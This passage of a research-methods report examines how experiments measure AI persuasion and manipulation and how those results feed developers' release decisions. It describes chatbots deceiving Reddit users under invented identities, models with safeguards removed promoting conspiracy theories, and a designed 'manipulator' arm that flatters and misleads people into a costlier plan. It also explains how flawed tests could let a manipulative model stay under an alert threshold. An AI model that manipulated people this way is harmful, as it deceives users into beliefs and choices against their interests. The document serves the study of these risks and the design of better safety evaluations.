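The more serious problem is that an average can hide a few people who are badly affected. Suppose 1% of users are in a state of mind in which a model could get half of them to stake money they would otherwise have kept, and the model has no effect on anyone else. The share of users staking money would rise by half a percentage point. That would be too small to detect in the finance experiments, where the margin of error for the difference between an AI arm and the cards was about ±4 points. Among 100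 million users, however, 500,000 people would stake money they would otherwise have kept.

Akbulut and colleagues leave personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future research. Exposing such people to manipulation in a study would be hard to justify, so this gap is likely to remain.

The two arguments are mostly about different quantities, the average effect and the worst effects. Captive participants and low stakes are good reason to think that the average effect on the public is smaller than the study's figures. The worst effects are probably larger, because the conversations were short and some groups were missing. A developer worried about severe harm should give more weight to the second point, because the average can be close to zero even when a small minority is severely harmed.

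### From a study to a release decision

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause extra harm on a severe scale. A lower "alert threshold" is meant to give warning before a model reaches that level.

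Google DeepMind's decision to release Gemini 3 Pro relied on a smaller study than the later one, which had 10,101 participants. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in Britain, with 421 in the AI condition and 189 who saw cards. The study measured behaviour through petitions and donations. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the results "did not near alert thresholds" and that the model was acceptable for release.

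The finding about the predecessor is weak. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 7 percentage points, so a real improvement of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Several such improvements in a row could add up to a large one. Comparing each new model with the same cards, as the company also did, protects against this. The behavioural measures did not cover finance, where the later study found its largest odds ratios.

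The published account of the manipulation tests does not give the alert threshold, so outsiders can't judge how far below it the model fell. If the threshold is an odds ratio, the company's choice of cards affects whether a model reaches it. With cards as effective as the health reviews, even a very persuasive model might stay below the threshold.

A larger gap lies between any odds ratio and the severe harm in the definition. A rough estimate of that harm needs three quantities:

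expected extra harm = people reached × increase in the chance of a harmful choice × harm per choice

The study provides evidence about only the middle one, using choices that were not harmful. The other two depend on how people will use the model and on who might misuse it, so they require judgement. The company calls its manipulation level exploratory and accepts that assessments of AI risk are partly subjective.

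Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) sets out what happens after each test result. A model below every critical level is acceptable for release as far as these risks are concerned. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely and may then add safeguards or, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level, change the threshold. A model at the critical level needs safeguards and a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable. A flaw that makes the measured effect too small can therefore prevent the closer assessment.

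### European rules and other developers

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also has developers judge whether a risk is acceptable. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and repeat the process until every risk is acceptable. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, notes that companies must also write scenarios showing how each risk could arise in the real world.

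Scenarios can cover factors that an experiment leaves out. For example, a company might describe a fraudster who uses its model to contact pensioners. It could estimate how many he would reach and how much each might lose, then use a human study to estimate how many would be persuaded. The resulting estimate of harm would still be rough, but a regulator could see which parts came from evidence and which from assumptions.

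Some developers test manipulation without human participants. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from a game called MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns. The first model loses if it says the codeword first or if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI reasoned that a model that does badly at such a simple test does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

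That conclusion doesn't follow, because the game requires a different skill from persuading a person, rather than less of the same skill. A model steering a conversation towards a codeword has to hide its target. A model arguing about housing policy can state its position openly and persuade people with facts, which is how AI systems have been most persuasive in experiments. A model could therefore be poor at the game and still be very good at arguing about policy.

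Other tests ask whether a model will try to persuade people of something harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 several leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost always attempted to persuade on controversial and conspiratorial topics. Refusal can be an effective safeguard. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. But a refusal does not show how persuasive the model would be if someone found a way around it, which only a study with people can measure.

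## Study designs that reduce artifacts

Researchers can reduce most artifacts, but rarely all of them in one study, because a design that removes one often adds another or raises an ethical problem. For example, a covert experiment on a public forum avoids paid exposure and observation effects, but its participants have not consented.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
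| Neutral chat as the control | Effects of chatting itself | Demand effects | An extra conversation to design and run |
| AI argues for or against at random | General drift in ratings | Agreement with whatever the AI says | No separate estimate for each side |
| Disguised follow-up | Most demand effects | Forgetting, which can look like demand | Deception |
| Trial lasting weeks | Limits of a single session | Assigned, paid use | Money and dropout |
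| Usage logs | Paid exposure | Self-selection | Privacy, and access for outsiders |
| Natural field experiment | Observation effects and paid exposure | Doubt about why an effect occurred | Consent |
| Simulated participants | Dropout and risk to people | Doubt about how people would respond | Accuracy |

### Control conversations

A control arm removes only the influences it shares with the treatment arm. In a hypothetical trial, support for a policy averages 50 among people who do nothing, 52 among people who chat with an AI about travel, 54 among people whose AI asks for their views on the policy without taking a side, and 60 among people whose AI argues for the policy.

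The persuasive chat adds 10 points compared with doing nothing and 8 compared with the travel chat, because 2 points come from chatting itself. It adds only 6 compared with the chat about the policy, because another 2 points come from thinking about the subject and putting a view into words. A study of persuasion or manipulation needs the comparison with the policy chat, because the other 4 points don't come from the AI's arguments.

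The control chat should also be as long as the persuasive one, or the arms will differ in tiredness and boredom. Researchers can fix the number of turns in both arms, or have the software give each control participant the same number of turns as someone in the treatment arm, instead of discarding people who left early, which could bias the result. Either method may keep people talking longer than they would choose to, which increases the exposure they get only because they are paid.

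Using the same AI in both arms also balances participants' beliefs about AI, as sham-AI arms do for systems that work in the background (see "Beliefs about AI that change how people behave with it"). However, a neutral chat does not balance demand effects.

### Arguing for both sides

Another way to deal with drift is to have the AI argue for a claim with some participants and against it with others. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used this design in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. The analysis included only people whose first rating of the theory was between 25 and 75 out of 100, so that belief had room to move either way. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated it again immediately afterwards.

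In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The experiments had no neutral arm. Suppose that ratings would have risen by 2 points after any conversation at all:

effect of arguing for = 13.7 − 2 = 11.7 points

effect of arguing against = 12.1 + 2 = 14.1 points

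The two effects add up to the 25.8-point gap between the arms whatever the drift, but the size of each effect depends on the drift. So does Costello and colleagues' conclusion that the model was as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. A third arm with a neutral chat would have measured the drift directly.

Randomly assigning the AI's side cancels out drift, which moves both arms in the same direction, but not participants' tendency to agree with whatever the AI says. That tendency moves the arms in opposite directions, just as persuasion does. If participants shift 4 points towards the AI's side out of politeness, the rise in one arm and the fall in the other each grow by 4 points, and 8 points of the 25.8-point difference between the arms are an artifact.

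In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory then read that the AI had misled them, and a second AI corrected the first one's false claims. Their belief in the theory ended up 5.8 points below where it had started. Good evidence could have caused this drop, but so could a habit of agreeing with the latest chatbot, especially since the message about being misled had made the right answer obvious.

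The third experiment helps limit how much agreement can explain. The researchers told the model to use only accurate information. Belief then rose by just 4.8 points when the model was told to promote the theory, but still fell by 11.2 points when it was told to debunk it. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. This implies that belief rose by about 8 points in the remaining promoting conversations.

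If people were simply agreeing with the AI, the quality of its arguments would not matter, and the rise should have stayed near the 12 points that the standard model achieved in the second experiment. Agreement can therefore account for at most about 8 of those 12 points, assuming it was equally strong in both experiments. Researchers could tighten this loose limit by adding an arm in which the AI argues badly for the same side, since a poor argument should reduce persuasion more than it reduces polite agreement.

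### Hiding the link between treatment and outcome

A disguised follow-up survey keeps participants from giving the answer the research team seems to want, because they don't connect the question with that team. For example, a week after people discuss housing policy with a chatbot, a different research account on the same platform could invite them to a survey on local services that includes the housing question among 30 others. Participants who gave their first answer only to be polite have no reason to repeat it to the second team, and they are less likely to feel that they must be consistent.

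If an effect shrinks between the conversation and the disguised survey, it may have come from demand, or participants may have forgotten the arguments. Researchers can separate these explanations by sending half the participants an open follow-up from the original team after the same delay. If the effect is 5 points in the open follow-up and 3 in the disguised one, the 2-point difference comes from participants recognising the study. Forgetting can't explain it, because both groups had a week to forget.

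This comparison requires a larger sample because each effect is estimated from half the participants, and the difference between two effects has more chance error than either alone. Detecting a 2-point difference between effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single 2-point effect.

Researchers can also record behaviour that participants do not regard as an answer. For example, De Freitas and his co-authors timed how long people kept chatting with an AI companion after saying goodbye, and probably few participants thought of this delay as an answer. A persuasion study could record which of two articles people open during a break. Such measures are harder to fake but also harder to interpret, since a person may open an article because she agrees with it or because she wants to check it.

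Both methods hide something from participants. The Belmont Report, the foundation of American research ethics, allows incomplete disclosure under three conditions, which List (2026) quotes in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*. The research must require it, the undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and researchers must have an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate. A disguised survey about housing could meet all three, but, as with other deceptions, the debriefing would make crowdworkers more suspicious of later studies.

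### Four weeks of use and millions of conversations

Researchers need longer studies to measure influence that builds up slowly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, practical ones or conversations on any topic. The outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

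*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier analysis of the trial. That analysis adjusted for how long people had used ChatGPT, and found that people assigned either of the two voices reported less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than those assigned text. People assigned personal conversations were lonelier, though less dependent, than those who chose their own subjects. The adjustment makes these results harder to trust, because the assigned condition may have affected how long people used the chatbot.

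OpenAI, which helped to run the trial, also analysed more than 3 million real conversations, and Phang and colleagues compare the two studies. In a preliminary sample of logs, most signs of emotional use, such as seeking support, appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. There was no clear evidence of such a difference when the trial assigned people to voice or text. People who want an emotional conversation apparently choose voice, so a researcher who had only the logs might have wrongly concluded that voice makes conversations more emotional.

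However, assigning how people used the chatbot may have hidden a real effect. Phang and colleagues expect that making people discuss subjects of little interest to them in a voice they did not choose reduced emotional use in the trial. Self-selection is the likelier explanation for the gap, but the two studies do not prove it.

Extreme users were much easier to find in the logs than in the trial. OpenAI drew its heavy users from the top 1,000 users by voice messages on a given day, when ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users. A random sample as large as the group that finished the trial, 981 people, would almost certainly include nobody like them. Most heavy users rarely or never showed a given sign of emotional use, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations.

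Neither study shows whether heavy use does harm. In the trial, the correlation between time spent with ChatGPT and change in socialising was −0.22, so differences in use accounted for about 5% of the variation. People who socialised less at the start also used it slightly more. Heavy use may have led people to withdraw, or a bad month may have caused both the heavy use and the withdrawal. The logs contain too little about users' lives to show which happened.

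Researchers could find out by randomising the amount of use, for example by sending some people daily reminders. Then

effect per extra daily minute = difference in outcome ÷ difference in daily minutes

If reminders add 10 minutes of chatbot use a day and reduce socialising by 0.1 points, each extra minute of use reduces socialising by 0.01 points. This calculation assumes that the reminders affect people only through their chatbot use, and it needs a large sample unless the reminders increase use substantially.

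The trial also had no chatbot-free control group. Participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month, but since all of them had used ChatGPT, the season or the weekly questionnaires could have caused these changes. Phang and colleagues say they would change this part of the design.

Long trials lose people as well. The researchers recruited 2,539 participants and offered $100 for finishing, but only 39% did. With about 327 finishers for each version of ChatGPT, a comparison of two versions would reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, before any gain from adjusting for earlier scores. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants. Comparing two equal groups from a sample of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.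 A finding of "no significant effect" after a month is therefore only modest evidence that there was no effect.

### Experiments on people who do not know

Companies could run randomized experiments during natural use by changing a chatbot for some users without telling them. List calls this a natural field experiment and applies the same term to the routine tests that large technology firms run on their customers. He classifies experiments by who takes part, in what setting, and whether they know about the study.

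| Type of experiment | Participants | Setting | Aware of the study | Remaining distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Whoever is convenient | Constructed | Yes | Population, setting, scrutiny, participation |
| Artefactual field | The people of interest | Constructed | Yes | Setting, scrutiny, participation |
| Framed field | The people of interest | Natural | Yes | Scrutiny, participation |
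| Natural field | The people of interest | Natural | No | None of the four |

Scrutiny here means the effects of being observed, and participation means the effect of including only people who agree to join. Under this scheme, a typical AI persuasion trial on Prolific is a laboratory experiment conducted online, and all four distortions make its result differ from the effect in ordinary life.

List uses the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another, to show how much experimental conditions affect behavior. In the usual version, 60–80% of people give something. In an experiment by Cherry and others, where people had earned the money and were fully anonymous, over 95% gave nothing. Because anonymity was not the only change, the comparison does not isolate its effect.

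List argues that researchers need both laboratory and natural field experiments. In a laboratory they can keep participants apart, ensure each gets the assigned treatment, and record every outcome. In a natural field experiment they control only the random assignment, so people may talk to one another, ignore the message or disappear from the data. If a chatbot changes behaviour in the field, it may also be impossible to tell which feature was responsible. The result holds for the people studied, so customers in Atlanta in 2026 may be a poor guide to customers in Phoenix in 2030.

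He argues that organisations constantly impose untested changes on the public, and that testing a change first is ethically better than introducing it without a test. He adds that natural field experiments carry minimal risk because they leave the ordinary environment intact. That may be true of experiments that change a price or reword a letter, but a chatbot built to deceive people changes their environment. Phang and colleagues take the stricter view that users should know about, and opt in to, any experiment on their emotional well-being.

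### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich ran a covert field experiment on AI persuasion in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts, none of which disclosed that an AI had written its comments.

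The setting avoided several artifacts. People read the comments without being paid, had chosen their own topics, and had no research team to please. Forum members also award a "delta" to replies that change their view, so researchers do not need to add their own question. But deltas are public, and members may award them for a clever argument rather than a lasting change of mind. People who ask strangers to challenge them may also be unusually easy to persuade.

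PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, drawing on New Scientist, reports that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. This is limited evidence that the AI argued better. Ordinary members chose where to comment and how much effort to make, so they were not a randomly assigned control group. The AI accounts could also invent identities to suit the discussion, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some of their success may have come from these false credentials, and a comparison with ordinary members cannot separate that effect from the quality of the arguments.

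Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers, who apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject's importance made it "crucial to conduct a study of this kind". They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

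The moderators replied, as quoted by Willison, that "it is not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects". They told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and that this team had manipulated members when it could have observed them. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method avoids deceiving members, but researchers cannot learn from it how a real poster would have answered the AI.

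The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication because it judged the insights important and the risks minimal. Ho (2025) reported that Reddit suspended the accounts and called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, Reddit was also making formal legal demands. The university later said that the researchers had decided not to publish.

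The Belmont conditions are American and did not bind a Swiss university, but they help show what was wrong with the study. It had to hide which comments came from an AI, but it did not obviously need an AI posing as a rape victim. Talking to one could distress a real survivor, which is hard to call a minimal risk. The researchers could also have asked the moderators for permission, and it was a poor excuse that the moderators would probably have refused.

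Covert experiments can also distort later studies in the same community. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people. If they do not, the next study there will measure persuasion among people who already suspect they may be talking to an AI.

Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the study in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but they don't reject field experiments. One transparent version would ask members to consent to receiving some AI-written replies at some point in the next six months. Few people would stay suspicious for that long, so much of the observation effect should fade. The experiment would still miss anyone who declined, and they may be the people who most distrust AI.

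### Simulated participants

Testing manipulation on simulated people would avoid the problem of consent and costs very little. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared about 1,200 real Americans with two simulated groups of similar size. In one group, a language model played people with the real participants' characteristics, and in the other it played invented people. Participants in all three groups either read a statement about climate change and plastic or talked with an ordinary or personalised chatbot.

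The real people's views barely changed. After adjusting for initial ratings, belief in climate change ended 7.5 points higher on a 100-point scale among the simulated copies than among the real people, and 11.1 points higher among the invented people. In the ordinary chat, support for climate policy rose by about 1.4 points among the real people, 5.0 among their copies and 10.1 among the invented people. A developer who relied on the invented group would have overestimated the chat's effect on policy support about sevenfold.

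Researchers can correct exaggerated effects in simulations by dividing them all by the same number only if simulated people respond most to the same strategies as real people. Across the four persuasion strategies, the correlation between simulated and real people's changes in climate belief was −0.89, so strategies that changed real people's beliefs more tended to change simulated people's beliefs less. With only four strategies, this correlation could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support using simulations to rank strategies.

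Before recruiting anyone, the team had already run 15,000 simulated interactions to choose which strategies to test, and it dropped the one based on scientific information. But in the large British trials, the models that gave people more information were the most persuasive. The team may have dropped a strategy that would have worked on real participants, and it could not have found the mistake in its later data.

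In manipulation studies, an exaggerated effect would cause false alarms, and a wrong ranking of tactics could lead a developer to restrict a harmless tactic and overlook a dangerous one. Simulated participants are still useful for finding software faults and checking that a model follows its instructions, but they cannot yet replace real participants in measuring how much people change.

### A worked design

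The following hypothetical study tests whether permission to manipulate makes a model better at getting people to make a choice that costs them money. Each participant receives a £4 bonus and chooses between two plans for paying it out. One plan deducts a fee of 20p and the other a fee of £1, and they are otherwise the same. The terms give one fee in pence and the other as a percentage, so participants have to think briefly to compare them.

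Participants can press a button to consult an AI assistant. Only then does the software randomly assign them to an arm:

- The helper explains both plans and has no goal.
- The honest persuader has a covert goal, to sell the dearer plan, but may use only accurate information and must state the fees if asked.
- The manipulator has the same goal and may also flatter, hurry or mislead.

The main result is the difference between the manipulator and the honest persuader in the share of people who choose the more expensive plan. Both recommend the same plan, so a tendency to agree with whatever the AI says should largely cancel out. Comparing the manipulator with the helper arm shows the effect of adding the covert goal. This comparison also removes drift, so the study doesn't need to use half its sample on an AI that argues for the cheaper plan, whose advice could only save people money.

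The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that 30% of people would choose the dearer plan with the honest persuader, and that a rise to 36% with the manipulator would matter. For a 90% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level,

people per arm = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 10.5 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,285

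If 5% of people drop out, the study must assign 1 ÷ 0.95 times as many. If outside chatbots produce another 5% of the answers, the measured effect shrinks by 5%, so the sample must grow by a further factor of 1 ÷ 0.95². Together, these adjustments raise the sample from 1,285 per arm to 1,285 ÷ 0.95³, or about 1,500, which makes 4,500 in total. If three in four participants press the button, the researchers must recruit 6,000. Paying each of them £1.50 for ten minutes' work plus a £3.80 bonus costs £31,800 before platform fees.

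A week later, everyone receives what looks like a routine payment notice. It states both fees in pounds and lets people switch plans with one click. The outcome is the share of people still on the more expensive plan. People who do nothing keep the plan they chose, so the follow-up includes everyone who made a choice. Some will stay on the more expensive plan only because they ignored the notice, but real customers also stay in bad contracts through inertia.

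The researchers then explain the deception and pay everyone £3.80, whichever plan they chose. An ethics committee would have to accept the week's delay. The manipulator may mislead people only about these two plans, not about fees in general, so that nobody relies on a false belief when managing a real bank account.

| Choice | Artifact it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment only when people ask for help | Paid exposure | People may ask more readily in a study |
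| Helper discusses the same plans | Effects of chatting and of thinking about the plans | Differences in length if people can leave early |
| Honest persuader with the same goal | Agreement with the AI's side | More agreement with an AI that flatters |
| The dearer plan costs 80p | Answers given to please | 80p is a small sum |
| One consent form that does not mention manipulation | Forewarning | Suspicion from earlier studies |
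| Payment notice after a week | Short-lived agreement | Inertia |
| Records of typing and pasting | AI-assisted responses (see "Answers that participants produce with AI tools") | Help that leaves no trace |

Researchers who still suspect demand effects could add the bounds described under "Participants who guess the purpose of a study". They should also publish their main comparison in advance, so that they cannot choose the most striking one afterwards.

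Researchers should also decide beforehand what a negative result would mean. If 30% of people chose the more expensive plan in both persuader arms, the true rates could still differ by about 3.5 percentage points, given the margin of error. Among a million customers who consulted such an assistant, that would be 35,000 more people on the worse plan. A developer who finds that number unacceptable needs a larger study before treating the result as grounds for release.
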